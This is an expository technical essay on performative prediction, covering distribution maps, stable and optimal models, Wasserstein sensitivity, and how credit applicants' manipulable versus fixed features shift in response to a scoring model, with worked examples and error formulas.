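# Performative prediction when only some features can be manipulated

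## Predictions that change the data they are tested on

Performative prediction is the part of machine learning theory that studies models whose predictions change the data they predict. Ordinary supervised learning fits a model to past examples and assumes that new cases will come from the same source. This assumption fails when people act on the predictions. Drivers crowd onto the route that a navigation app predicts will be fastest, which slows it down. A bank charges a higher interest rate to a borrower it rates as risky, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) named the subject and formalized it. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes an utterance that performs an action instead of describing something, such as saying "I apologize" to make an apology.

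Economists encountered the problem long before machine learning researchers did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to Oskar Morgenstern in their 2023 survey *Performative Prediction*, which shares its main title with the founding paper. Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would move the economy and so invalidate itself. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that a correct public forecast is possible in principle, because if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast comes true after publication. But in machine learning, a model that scores many individuals from a few features will get some of them wrong whatever its parameters, so a model whose predictions hold up after deployment need not be the one with the smallest error.

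A lender's model might predict default from credit-line utilisation (the share of available credit that an applicant is using), the number of open credit lines, and age. An applicant who learns how the model works can pay down a balance or close a credit line before applying, but can't change their age. A feature is *manipulable* if people can spend money or effort to change its recorded value in response to the model.

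Perdomo and colleagues simulated a larger version of this case using 18,357 records from a public credit-scoring dataset. They let three of the 10 features respond to the model (utilisation, the number of open credit lines and the number of real-estate loans) and kept the other seven, including age, fixed. The records are real, but the researchers assumed how the features would respond, as is normal in this field. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) report in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that they know of no work that based its account of the response on deploying a series of models on a real population and recording the data that followed each one.

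### The distribution map and two kinds of good model

Let θ be the model's parameters, which in a linear score are one weight per feature. The *distribution map* assigns to each θ the distribution D(θ) of features and outcomes that results from deploying the model with those parameters. If the lender penalises high utilisation heavily, D(θ) contains more applicants with low balances than it would under a lighter penalty. In ordinary supervised learning, D(θ) is the same for every θ.

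This is a fairly drastic simplification. The same model always leads to the same distribution, whatever the lender deployed before. The map also describes the population after everyone has finished adjusting. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this could take years when applicants learn only gradually how a lending model works. Finally, the map lets people react to the model's exact parameters, which most lenders keep private. The basic theory keeps all three assumptions, though extensions relax each of them.

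Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of model θ on a case z, where z consists of a person's features and outcome. The *performative risk* of θ is its expected loss on the data that θ itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The parameter θ affects performative risk through both the loss and the data. The *performative optimum* θ_PO is the model with the lowest performative risk. A *performatively stable* model θ_PS has the lowest expected loss of all models on D(θ_PS), the distribution that results from deploying it. A lender that has deployed a stable model can collect fresh data, retrain, and get the same model back.

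The lender can check stability with the data it has, but not optimality, because data gathered under one model generally do not show how another model would perform once deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since nothing in the data contradicts them even when a better model exists. A stable model may also fail to exist. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model predicts a single number θ between 0 and 1 under squared loss, and the outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining therefore alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The performative optimum is ½, with a loss of ¼.

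### A biased coin

The two notions come apart even when both models exist. In the standard example, also from Perdomo and colleagues, a feature X is either +1 or −1, and a coin comes up heads (Y = 1) with probability

½ + μX + εθX.

The model predicts ½ + θX, and its loss is the squared error. μ, between 0 and ½, measures how much real information the feature carries. ε, which is less than ½ − μ, measures how strongly the prediction shifts the outcome toward the predicted value.

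Suppose that model φ is deployed and generates the data, and that someone evaluates model θ on them. Since (Y − ½)² always equals ¼ and X² always equals 1, the expected loss is

¼ − 2θ(μ + εφ) + θ².

All three solutions follow from this line.

- With no feedback (ε = 0), the best θ is μ. This is the supervised-learning solution, θ_SL = μ.
- With φ held fixed, the best θ is μ + εφ. Stability requires θ = φ, which gives θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε).
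- With φ set equal to θ before minimising, the loss becomes ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε).

For μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2 the numbers are as follows.

| Deployed model | θ | Predicted chance of heads when X = 1 | Actual chance | Performative risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised learning | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
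| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The stable model exactly predicts the chance of heads for the coin it produces. The optimal model overstates its coin's chance of heads by almost seven percentage points, but its loss is lower because its extreme predictions push the coin further from even odds, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two sources of low risk *learning* (fitting the current data well) and *steering* (changing the data so that it is easier to predict). On the data that the stable model generates, θ = 0.333 has a loss of 0.1944, which is 0.0069 higher than the stable model's. Deploying θ = 0.333 changes the data, and this steering lowers its loss by 0.0111, which more than offsets the worse fit. But performative risk measures only prediction error. A lender that lowers it by steering has made borrowers more predictable, which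 may or may not be good for them.

The definitions cover both the coin example, where the prediction changes the outcome but not the feature, and the lending simulation, where it changes features but not the outcome.

### How far the data move

Measuring the size of a response requires a distance between distributions, and this literature mostly uses the *Wasserstein-1 distance*, W₁, also called the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth with total mass 1, W₁ is the least average distance the earth must travel to turn one pile into the other.

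Suppose that half of the applicants have 2 open credit lines and half have 4, and that after deployment half have 1 and half have 3. One plan moves the half at 2 to 1 and the half at 4 to 3, for an average distance of 1. Another plan moves the half at 4 to 1 and the half at 2 to 3, for an average distance of 2. No plan has a smaller average distance than the first, so W₁ = 1. If all the applicants had started with 3 lines and a fifth had closed one, W₁ would have been 0.2. W₁ depends on both how many people move and how far they move.

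Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, state the definition in terms of couplings. A coupling of two distributions P and Q is a joint distribution of a pair (X, Y) in which X has distribution P and Y has distribution Q; in other words, it is a transport plan. Then

W₁(P, Q) = the minimum of E‖X − Y‖ over all couplings of P and Q.

Chewi and colleagues contrast this with total variation distance, which depends only on whether points differ, not how far apart they are. In the credit-line example, total variation equals 1, its maximum, and would still equal 1 if every applicant had opened fifty new lines, whereas W₁ would be 50. W₁ is also preferable here because a bound on how far the data moves gives a bound on the change in risk. If a loss changes by at most L when the data point moves by one unit, its expected value changes by at most L·W₁ when the distribution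 moves.

One value of W₁ matters more than any other for what follows. Let P be the distribution of X, with a finite mean, and let Pₐ be the distribution of X + a, for a fixed vector a. Then W₁(P, Pₐ) = ‖a‖, by two inequalities:

1. Pair each x with x + a. Every grain of earth travels exactly ‖a‖, so W₁ ≤ ‖a‖.
2. In any coupling, E‖X − Y‖ ≥ ‖E[X] − E[Y]‖ = ‖a‖ by Jensen's inequality, so W₁ ≥ ‖a‖.

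This value does not depend on the shape of P. Barrera, da Costa and Högele (2025), in *Ergodicity bounds in the Sliced Wasserstein distance for Schur stable autoregressive processes*, state that it is the same for the Wasserstein distances of every order r ≥ 1. These distances average the r-th power of the distance travelled and then take the r-th root.

If every applicant lowers utilisation by 0.3 and the number of open lines by 0.4, and age stays fixed, the distribution moves by √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. This sum is meaningful only if the features have comparable units. Perdomo and colleagues first rescale every feature to unit variance, so a change of 0.3 is three tenths of a standard deviation.

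With a distance in hand, they define the strength of the feedback. A distribution map is *ε-sensitive* if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

Similar models then produce similar data, and ε = 0 gives the static setting. The coin is ε-sensitive, with the same ε that appears in its definition. Replacing θ by θ′ changes the probability of heads by ε|θ − θ′| at either value of X, so that much probability mass moves a distance of 1 between tails and heads. Repeated retraining converges to a stable model if ε is small enough and certain other conditions hold.

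In the credit simulation, each manipulable feature shifts by ε times its weight, in the direction that lowers the predicted risk of default, and outcomes do not change. Two models therefore produce shifted copies of the same distribution. By the pure-shift result, the distance between these copies is exactly ε times the length of the difference between the models' weights on the manipulable features alone. Two lending models that differ only in their weight on age thus produce identical data. The general bound ε‖θ − θ′‖ still holds for them, but it is loose because it counts the difference in weight on a feature that applicants cannot manipulate.

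### Strategic classification

The lending case belongs to an older line of work. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that the number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school. If a school used this number for admissions, the number would soon lose its predictive value, since parents can fill an attic with unread books. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

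Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f that labels each person +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant sees f and may then change a person's features from x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). Contestant wants to maximize f(x′) minus this cost, and Jury wants f(x′) to match the label that the original features x deserve. Going from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2, so if keeping x costs nothing, Contestant changes a rejected person's features only when some accepted set of features costs less than 2 to reach. Because Jury commits to f before Contestant responds, this is a Stackelberg game, and Jury has to anticipate the response when choosing f.

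Perdomo and colleagues show that this is performative prediction with a particular distribution map. A case from D(θ) is a person (x, y) drawn from a baseline population, with x replaced by the features that maximise the person's utility minus cost under model θ, and y unchanged. Jury's best strategy is then the performative optimum. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the model can handle unchangeable features, such as date of birth, by giving any change to them an infinite cost. They add that some features can move in only one direction, such as the number of previous loans, which can rise but not fall.

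Performative prediction is broader than strategic classification because the definition of D(θ) does not require a cost function or an intention to game anything. For example, the drivers who congest the recommended road are not trying to fool the navigation app. Performative prediction also allows outcomes to change, as they do in the coin example, while this version of strategic classification keeps them fixed.

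### Two ways to leave a feature out

A real lender does not know its distribution map. It sees data only from the predictors it has deployed, so to choose among the others it has to estimate how applicants would respond to them. Lin and Zrnic (2024), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, study lenders and other learners that use a *response model* to do this. A response model is a parametric estimate of the distribution map that is fitted to data from trial deployments and may be wrong. A manipulable feature can therefore be left out of either the response model or the predictor that produces the score, and the consequences differ.

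An *omitted response* is the error of modeling a manipulable feature as fixed while the predictor still uses it. Lin and Zrnic give the basic case, in which the learner's model of the shift omits one weight that affects the data. The lender makes this error if it expects applicants to pay down their balances but keep all their credit lines, even though its score rewards closing some.

A *dropped feature* is one that the learner removes from the predictor, so nobody has a reason to change it. For example, if the lender removes the number of open credit lines from the score, borrowers no longer have an incentive to close them, but the lender also loses whatever information that number provided about the risk of default.

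## Which features respond to the model, and how the response is written down

In the simplest account of the response, each person weighs a better score against the cost of getting it. A person with features x₀ receives the score θᵀx₀, the sum of their features weighted by θ, and values each extra point at one unit of money. If they change their features by a, they gain θᵀa and pay ½aᵀHa, where H is a symmetric matrix of manipulation costs. The diagonal entries of H set the cost of changing each feature alone, and the off-diagonal entries set the extra cost or saving from changing two features together. For now, assume that every change has a positive, finite cost.

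The person picks the a that maximises θᵀa − ½aᵀHa. The derivative is θ − Ha, and setting it to zero gives

a = H⁻¹θ = Kθ.

Completing the square confirms that this is the maximum:

θᵀa − ½aᵀHa = ½θᵀKθ − ½(a − Kθ)ᵀH(a − Kθ).

The last term is never positive and is zero at a = Kθ, so this choice maximizes the total. The person's score then rises by θᵀKθ, and the cost of the change equals half of that gain.

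The starting point x₀ does not appear in the answer, so everyone moves by the same amount in the same direction. An applicant who was certain to get the loan pays down as much debt as one on the borderline, which is hard to believe. This result follows from the assumption that every point of score is worth the same. The quadratic cost is easier to defend. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of income, which a second job can raise a little but is very hard to raise a lot.

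Signs and symbols vary between papers. In the credit simulation of Perdomo and colleagues, applicants want a low score, so their features move by −Kθ. The cost there is ‖a‖²/(2ε), which makes ε the response strength of every manipulable feature. Kehrenberg and colleagues' catalogue of shift models uses ε for the cost instead, and the features move by θ/ε, so a larger ε means a weaker response rather than a stronger one.

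### Features that cannot move

An unchangeable feature has an infinite cost. To see what this does to K, take two features and let the cost of changing the second grow without limit. Writing a matrix row by row, with a semicolon between rows, H = [h, c; c, t] has the inverse

K = [t, −c; −c, h] / (ht − c²),

which tends to [1/h, 0; 0, 0] as t grows. The interaction cost c drops out too, since nobody ever changes both features at once. With more features the result is the same. If S is the set of manipulable features, people choose only the changes in S, and their best choice is the inverse of the S-by-S block of H times θ_S, the weights on those features. All other entries of K are zero.

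The entry in row i and column j of the matrix K is how far feature i moves per unit of weight on feature j. Row i is therefore zero when feature i never moves, and column j is zero when the weight on feature j doesn't move any feature. The row and column for age are both zero.

For example, suppose a creditworthiness score has weights of −0.6 on utilisation, −0.2 on the number of open credit lines and 0.5 on age, with all features measured in standard deviations. The diagonal costs are 2 for utilisation, 0.5 for credit lines and infinite for age, with no interactions. Then K has 0.5, 2 and 0 on its diagonal, and applicants lower utilisation by 0.3 and credit lines by 0.4. Credit lines change more, although their weight is only a third as large, because their cost coefficient is a quarter as large. The score rises by 0.26, and the effort cost is 0.13.

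By the pure-shift result, the distance between the data of two models θ and θ′ is exactly

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) = ‖K(θ − θ′)‖.

When K is diagonal with entries kᵢ, this is the square root of the sum of kᵢ²(θᵢ − θ′ᵢ)² over the manipulable features. It is at most k_max‖θ_S − θ′_S‖, where k_max is the largest of the kᵢ. In the example, k_max is 2. Changing the weight on credit lines by 0.1 moves the data by 0.2, and the same change to the weight on utilisation moves them by 0.05.

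### Location families

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, treat the response Kθ as one case of a broader class, the location-scale families. A data point z, which contains a person's features and outcome, has the form

z = (Σ₀ + Σ(θ))z₀ + μ₀ + Mθ,

where z₀ comes from a fixed distribution with mean zero, Σ₀ and μ₀ are constants, and both Σ(θ) and Mθ are linear in θ. (They write μ for the matrix M.) The term Mθ moves the whole distribution, and Σ(θ) stretches or squeezes it. Without Σ(θ) this is a location family.

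The stretching term matters for a feature like utilisation. Under a location family, an applicant who uses 10% of their credit lowers that figure by as many points as one who uses 90%, which can put the first applicant below zero. If applicants instead pay off a share of their balance that grows in proportion to the penalty, people with large balances move furthest and the distribution narrows as it shifts. For families with a stretching term, Miller and colleagues bound W₁ by pairing each person under one model with the same person under the other and averaging the distance between the two.

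Lin and Zrnic use a location family in which only some of the weights have any effect:

z = z₀ + Mθ_I.

Here I is the set of weights that cause a shift, and M has one column for each weight in I and one row for each entry of z. For the response Kθ, M consists of the columns of K that belong to manipulable features, plus a row of zeros for the outcome, which does not change. The smallest valid sensitivity ε is the largest singular value of M, which is the largest factor by which M can multiply a vector's length.

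### Weights that cause movement and features that move

The statement that only some features respond can therefore refer to the columns of M, which correspond to the weights that cause movement, or to its rows, which correspond to the features that move. Lin and Zrnic's set I selects columns. In an appendix, Miller and colleagues separate the rows by splitting the variables into "static" and "performative", where a static variable has the same distribution whatever model the learner deploys. In their version of the credit simulator, applicants' features shift by εBθ, where the matrix B selects the features that move. If B is diagonal, only the weights on those same features cause movement.

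This holds in general when costs do not interact. With a cost of 2 for utilisation and an infinite cost for age, K is as follows.

| | Per unit of weight on utilisation | Per unit of weight on age |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilisation moves by | 0.5 | 0 |
| Age moves by | 0 | 0 |

Utilisation has the only non-zero row and the only non-zero column.

Suppose the number of open credit lines replaces age. Closing a line removes its credit limit, which raises utilisation, so lowering both numbers is harder than lowering either one. With both diagonal costs equal to 2 and the interaction equal to 1, H = [2, 1; 1, 2].

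| | Per unit of weight on utilisation | Per unit of weight on credit lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilisation moves by | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Credit lines move by | −1/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose that the lender scores utilisation alone, with a weight of −0.6. Only one weight causes movement, so M is the first column of this matrix, and both entries in that column are non-zero. Applicants lower utilisation by 0.4 and open 0.2 more credit lines, in standard deviations. The score ignores credit lines, but opening them is an easy way to lower utilisation. If the number of lines had been fixed, utilisation would have fallen by only 0.3. A feature that the score ignores can therefore affect how far the scored features move.

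The interaction also makes the population more sensitive. The largest singular value of K is 1, which exceeds every entry in the table. With the same diagonal costs but no interaction, it would be 0.5. A lender that estimated each feature's response to its own weight and used the largest as ε would underestimate ε.

Under this theory, H is symmetric, so K is too, and a feature with a zero row in the full matrix must also have a zero column. This assumes that people respond to all the weights. If the lender uses both features but discloses only its weight on utilisation, applicants may act as if the other weight were zero. The second column of M is then zero even though the second row is not. A learner that leaves out a nonzero column makes the error called an omitted response.

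### Other models of the response

Kehrenberg and colleagues place almost all the shift models in this literature in one large class. Models in this class draw a person from a base population, then apply a transformation that depends on θ. The fixed features are easy to identify because the transformation doesn't change them. Whether the weight on a fixed feature matters is less obvious, and the answer depends on the model.

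| Response | What happens to a fixed feature | What the weight on a fixed feature does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear gain, quadratic cost | Nothing | Nothing |
| Move to a threshold within a budget | Nothing | Changes who can reach the threshold |
| Resample after rejection | Keeps its value, but its relation to other features changes | Changes who resamples |
| Only the outcome changes | All features are fixed | Changes outcomes through the prediction |
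| Group shares change | Each person's value stays, but the overall distribution can change | Can change who applies |

In some of Lin and Zrnic's simulations, the cost grows with the cube of the change rather than its square. If changing a feature by a costs |a|³/(2β), where β sets how easily people respond, a positive weight θ leads to a change of √(2βθ/3). Weights on fixed features still cause no change, but the response is no longer linear, and very small weights have large effects. For β = 2, a weight of 0.01 moves the feature by about 0.115, compared with 0.02 under the corresponding quadratic cost. The square root is infinitely steep at zero, so no finite ε covers models whose weights are close to zero. The sensitivity bound therefore requires small changes to be costly enough.

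#### Thresholds

Many decisions are all or nothing, such as the rule Lin and Zrnic describe, which accepts a person if θᵀx is at least T, with θ scaled to length 1. Each person can move a distance of at most β. Those who fall short of T by no more than β move straight to the boundary, and everyone else stays put. This concentrates people at the threshold rather than shifting the whole population.

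When only the features in S can change, the smallest change that adds g to the score of a person who falls short by g is gθ_S/‖θ_S‖², where θ_S is the vector of the model's weights on those features. The length of this change is g/‖θ_S‖. People move only if that length is at most β, so g can be at most β‖θ_S‖, which is a narrower band than when they can change every feature.

For example, suppose the weights are −0.6 on utilisation and 0.8 on age, with a budget of 1. An applicant who falls short by 0.5 lowers utilisation by 0.83, which is within the budget. An applicant who falls short by 0.7 would have to lower it by 1.17, which exceeds the budget, and so changes nothing. If age could change too, a move of 0.7 would be enough.

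The row for age is still zero, since nobody's age changes, but the weight on age now affects applicants' utilisation. It changes how many points each applicant is short, and because θ has length 1, a larger weight on age leaves less weight for utilisation. A bound that uses only the weights on manipulable features was exact for quadratic costs but fails here.

#### Resampling

A shifted record may describe nobody who could exist. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid this by having rejected people copy others instead of optimising. Their procedure draws a person from the base population and rejects them with probability g(x). A person who passes keeps their features. A rejected person is replaced by a fresh draw, which the procedure keeps without a second test. If p is the original density and C is the average rejection probability,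 the new density is

p_θ(x) = p(x)(1 − g(x) + C).

Suppose half the applicants have few credit lines and face a 20% chance of rejection, while the other half have many and face a 60% chance. Then C is 0.4, and the share with few lines rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × (1 − 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.6.

The rejection probability in this work is the model's score plus a constant δ, so even a person with a score of zero may be rejected and resample. With δ = 0.9, one of the settings in the experiments, everyone's chance of rejection is between 0.9 and 1, so nearly everyone resamples and the model has little influence over who does.

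In the loan simulation, rejected applicants replace their strategic features, such as the number of credit lines, with those from another record, and keep their fixed features, such as monthly income. If the two kinds of feature are independent, the formula still holds, except that C becomes the average rejection probability among people with the same fixed features. The distribution of income doesn't change, but the relation between income and credit lines does, because income affects the score and therefore who draws new strategic features.

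Mofakhami and colleagues rely on this independence for their theoretical guarantee. This assumption is strong for credit data, where people with higher incomes presumably hold more real-estate loans. When the features are not independent, copying only some of them can create the unrealistic combinations that resampling was supposed to prevent.

Resampling also calls for a different measure of distance. Mofakhami and colleagues use the χ² divergence, which is infinite if one distribution has mass where the other has none. It stays finite under full resampling, which only changes how common each existing record is. It is generally infinite for a location family applied to a finite dataset, because even a small shift moves every record to a point that was previously empty. W₁ stays small under such a shift.

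#### Fixed features in changing data

The data can respond to the model even when no feature can be manipulated. Mofakhami and colleagues cite 2022 work by Celestine Mendler-Dünner and colleagues in which predictions influence only the outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues write such models as x = x₀ and y = Γ(x₀, f_θ(x₀), ξ), where f_θ(x₀) is the prediction for that person and ξ is random noise. In the terms used above, every feature row is zero, but any weight that changes the prediction can still change the outcome.

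The distribution of a fixed feature can also change. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a model by Jin and colleagues in which the population consists of two groups, and deploying θ changes the groups' shares but not their members. If a lender penalises age and older applicants go elsewhere, the average age of its applicants falls even though no individual's age has changed in response. Age is then a performative variable in Miller and colleagues' sense, because its distribution depends on the model, but it is still not a manipulable feature.

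### Features that are hard to classify

Some features move only because another one does. Closing a credit line, for instance, also lowers an applicant's total credit limit. Suppose that people can change the number of lines by a at a cost of ½ha², and that the total limit then changes by ra. An applicant who understands this gains (θ₁ + rθ₂)a and chooses a = (θ₁ + rθ₂)/h, so that

K = [1, r; r, r²] / h.

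The total limit has a non-zero row and a non-zero column in K. Even a score that used only this feature would give people a reason to open or close lines, so the feature is manipulable although nobody changes it directly. This K has no inverse, because any change that breaks the link between the two features has an infinite cost. The infinite cost applies here to a combination of two features, rather than to a single feature as it did for age.

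If applicants overlook the link, they choose a = θ₁/h and the matrix becomes [1, 0; r, 0]/h. The total limit still changes, but its weight has no effect on what applicants do. Whether the total limit has a zero column therefore depends both on what applicants know about their finances and on what they can change.

Other features are changeable for some people and not for others. An applicant with savings can pay down a balance next week, while one without savings may have no way to do it. Let a share q of the population respond by Kθ and the rest not at all. The two inequalities behind the pure-shift result now give

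W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) = q‖K(θ − θ′)‖.

W₁ is the same as if everyone had responded with strength qK, but the distributions differ because only some people in the true population move. If 80% of people move by 0.5, a location family with the correct average shift moves everyone by 0.4. Responders are then 0.1 away from their predicted positions and everyone else is 0.4 away, so the W₁ error can be as large as 0.16.

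Miller and colleagues allow for a version of this in their appendix by letting the sensitivity depend on the static variables. For example, an age group that cannot respond has a sensitivity of zero. Lin and Zrnic consider a population in which a share p behaves arbitrarily and a response model describes everyone else correctly. The model's error is then at most p in total variation distance, however far the unpredictable people move.

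In a single snapshot, people who have not reacted yet can also be mistaken for people who cannot react. In one model that Kehrenberg and colleagues describe, only part of the population reacts to a new deployment at each step. After the first step, this can look just like a population in which the remaining people cannot react at all.

Finally, some features, such as the number of previous loans, can only rise. We can write this by giving decreases an infinite cost and increases a response strength k. The feature then rises by kθ if its weight θ is positive and does not move if the weight is negative. If a lender rewards a long borrowing history, people will take out small loans to build one, but if the lender penalises it, they cannot erase their past loans. So the feature is effectively manipulable only when the lender's model gives it a positive weight.

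This response has a kink at zero, so it is a location family only over models whose weights on the feature have the same sign. The sensitivity bound still holds with ε = k, because flattening the negative half of a straight line to zero never makes it steeper. If a learner tries weights spread symmetrically around zero and fits one straight line by least squares, it gets a misleading average slope of k/2. This is half the true slope for positive weights, and the fitted line also predicts a response to negative weights when there is none.

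## How a model performs when part of its input shifts

If people raise their scores without changing their outcomes, the model's predictions become too high. How much accuracy the model loses depends on the weights, the intercept (the constant added to every prediction), and whether everyone responds alike. For a linear predictor with squared error, we can calculate the increase in error exactly.

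### The error after people respond

Let the prediction be θᵀx + b, where b is the intercept. Measure each feature and the outcome Y as deviations from their averages before anyone responded, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features at that time. Let θ* be the weights that best predict Y from these unmanipulated features, so that

Y = θ*ᵀX + e,

where e has mean zero and variance σ² and is uncorrelated with every feature. After deployment everyone's features become X + Kθ, while Y stays the same. The prediction error is therefore

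θᵀ(X + Kθ) + b − Y = (θ − θ*)ᵀX + (b + θᵀKθ) − e.

The bracket b + θᵀKθ is the same number for everyone, and both X and e average zero and are uncorrelated with each other. All the cross terms therefore vanish when we square the error and take its average, which gives the formula in Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Feature Selection*:

PR(θ, b) = (θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*) + (b + θᵀKθ)² + σ².

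Every linear model has a performative risk of at least σ². The term with Σ is the usual error from using weights other than θ*. The squared bracket is the error caused by the response, which raises everyone's score by θᵀKθ and makes every prediction too high by that amount unless b cancels it. When K is diagonal, θᵀKθ is the sum of kᵢθᵢ² over the manipulable features, so the weights on fixed features don't contribute to it. Below, a model's *excess error* is its performative risk minus σ².

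### Two features, one of which moves

Suppose that there are two independent features with variance 1, that θ* = (1, 1), and that K = diag(0.5, 0). People can change the first feature but not the second. The excess error is

(θ₁ − 1)² + (θ₂ − 1)² + (b + 0.5θ₁²)².

The best θ₂ is always 1, which leaves θ₁ and b.

Training on the old data gives the intercept b = 0, because all the averages are zero there. An institution would use this intercept if it fitted its model once, on data from before anyone had a reason to manipulate them. Kaur and colleagues have in mind Medicare Advantage, a programme in which the US government pays private insurers according to risk scores built from patients' recorded diagnoses. With b = 0 and the old weights (1, 1), everyone's score rises by 0.5, so the excess error is 0.25.

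Now let the learner retrain, but keep b at zero. If the deployed model has first weight φ₁, the first feature in the new data is centred on 0.5φ₁. A model with first weight θ₁ has an excess error of (θ₁ − 1)² + (0.5φ₁θ₁)² on those data, which is lowest at

θ₁ = 1 / (1 + φ₁²/4).

At the stable point, θ₁ = φ₁, so θ₁ + θ₁³/4 = 1 and θ₁ is about 0.848. The optimum comes from setting φ₁ = θ₁ before minimising. The excess error is then (θ₁ − 1)² + θ₁⁴/4, which is lowest where θ₁³ + 2θ₁ = 2, at about 0.771.

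| Model, with b = 0 | θ₁ | Cost of moving θ₁ away from 1 | Cost of the shift | Excess error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on old data | 1.000 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| Stable | 0.848 | 0.0232 | 0.1291 | 0.1523 |
| Optimal | 0.771 | 0.0525 | 0.0883 | 0.1408 |

The stable weight is higher than the optimal one because retraining treats the shift as fixed, even though a smaller weight would have caused a smaller shift.

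Retraining doesn't improve the model at every step, either. When retraining starts from the old weights, θ₁ goes from 1 to 0.800, then 0.862, then 0.843, and eventually settles at 0.848. The excess error falls from 0.250 to 0.142 in the first round, then rises to 0.157, drops to 0.151 and eventually settles at 0.152. Stopping after the first round would have given a lower error, but no one could have inferred this from the model's stability alone.

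### What an intercept can fix

If the learner can also refit the intercept, one retraining removes all of this excess error. Under the old model, everyone's first feature is 0.5 too high, so the best fit to the resulting data keeps the weights at (1, 1) and sets b = −0.5. People respond to the weights and not to the intercept, so they raise the feature by 0.5 again after redeployment, and the new intercept exactly cancels the rise. The retrained model is both stable and optimal.

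The same holds for any K and any number of manipulable features, as long as everyone moves by the same amount. Subtracting a constant recovers the original features, so the response destroys no information about the outcome. The response still takes effort, 0.25 per person in this example. That effort raises each score by 0.5, but the intercept then falls by 0.5 and cancels the gain.

A learner has to know K to set the intercept before deployment. Kaur and colleagues give an example with one feature, whose best weight is 1 and whose response strength could be between 0.5 and 2.5. If the learner keeps the weight at 1 and sets the intercept for a strength of 1.5, the excess error can be as high as 1. If it halves the weight and uses no intercept, the excess error is at most 0.64, because the shift grows with the square of the weight. Combining a weight of ½ with an intercept of −0.375 lowers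 the maximum to about 0.31.

Refitting the intercept after deployment doesn't require knowing K, but it relies on people starting from the same place each time. If each deployment instead moves them another 0.5 from their current position, the intercept is always one round behind, and the excess error stays at 0.25 however often the learner retrains.

### When some people respond and others do not

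Now let half of the people respond with strength 1 and the other half not respond at all, so that the average strength is still 0.5. Let R be 1 for people who respond and 0 for the rest, and suppose for the moment that R is independent of the features and of e. With θ₂ = 1, the excess error is

(θ₁ − 1)² + E[(b + Rθ₁²)²] = (θ₁ − 1)² + (b + θ₁²/2)² + θ₁⁴/4.

The intercept can remove the average rise in scores, θ₁²/2, but not the variance of the rise across people, θ₁⁴/4. With the best intercept, the remaining error is (θ₁ − 1)² + θ₁⁴/4. This is the same expression as for a uniform response without an intercept, so the values are again 0.25 for the old weights, about 0.152 at the stable point and about 0.141 at the optimum. Keeping the old intercept with the old weights raises the error to 0.50. The retraining rule is also the same. The first feature now has variance 1 + φ₁²/4 and its covariance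 with the outcome is still 1, so its fitted weight is 1/(1 + φ₁²/4).

More generally, if the response matrix K varies from person to person independently of X and e, and has average K̄, then

PR(θ, b) = (θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*) + (b + θᵀK̄θ)² + Var(θᵀKθ) + σ².

A shift in the input destroys information mainly because applicants respond by different amounts. Two applicants may have the same recorded utilisation because one has always kept a low balance and the other paid off a large one last week. A lender that sees only the record can't tell them apart. If both had paid off the same amount, their records would still differ as much as their habits do.

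The Wasserstein distance doesn't capture this difference. When the learner deploys the old weights, the data move by W₁ = 0.5 in both versions of the example. Everyone moves by 0.5 in the first version, while half of the people move by 1 in the second. With a refitted intercept, the old weights have an excess error of zero in the first version and 0.25 in the second.

In *Muddled Information* (2019), the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik reach a similar conclusion with a different model. In their model, people differ both in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how good they are at gaming. An observer sees only what they do. As the stakes rise, behaviour reveals more about people's skill at gaming and less about what they would naturally have done, which is usually what the observer wants to know. If everyone were equally good at gaming, the observer could subtract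 its effect.

Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) studies how to build a score when only the people being scored know how easily they can distort each feature. The most accurate score puts less weight on some features than a naive prediction would, to discourage distortion, and more weight on others. In the two-feature example, the score only reduces weight, because the features are independent and the fixed one cannot substitute for the manipulable one. If their correlation is 0.5, the optimal weights are about 0.735 on the manipulable feature and 1.132 on the fixed one, and the excess error falls to about 0.126.

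#### Who responds also matters

Uneven responses add less error if the learner can predict who will respond. Suppose the second feature is normally distributed and only people with a positive value respond. If the learner keeps θ₁ at 1, lowers θ₂ from 1 to about 0.60 and refits the intercept, the excess error is about 0.09 instead of 0.25. If it also adds a yes-or-no feature for whether the second feature is positive, it can subtract the response for exactly the people who responded, and the excess error is zero.

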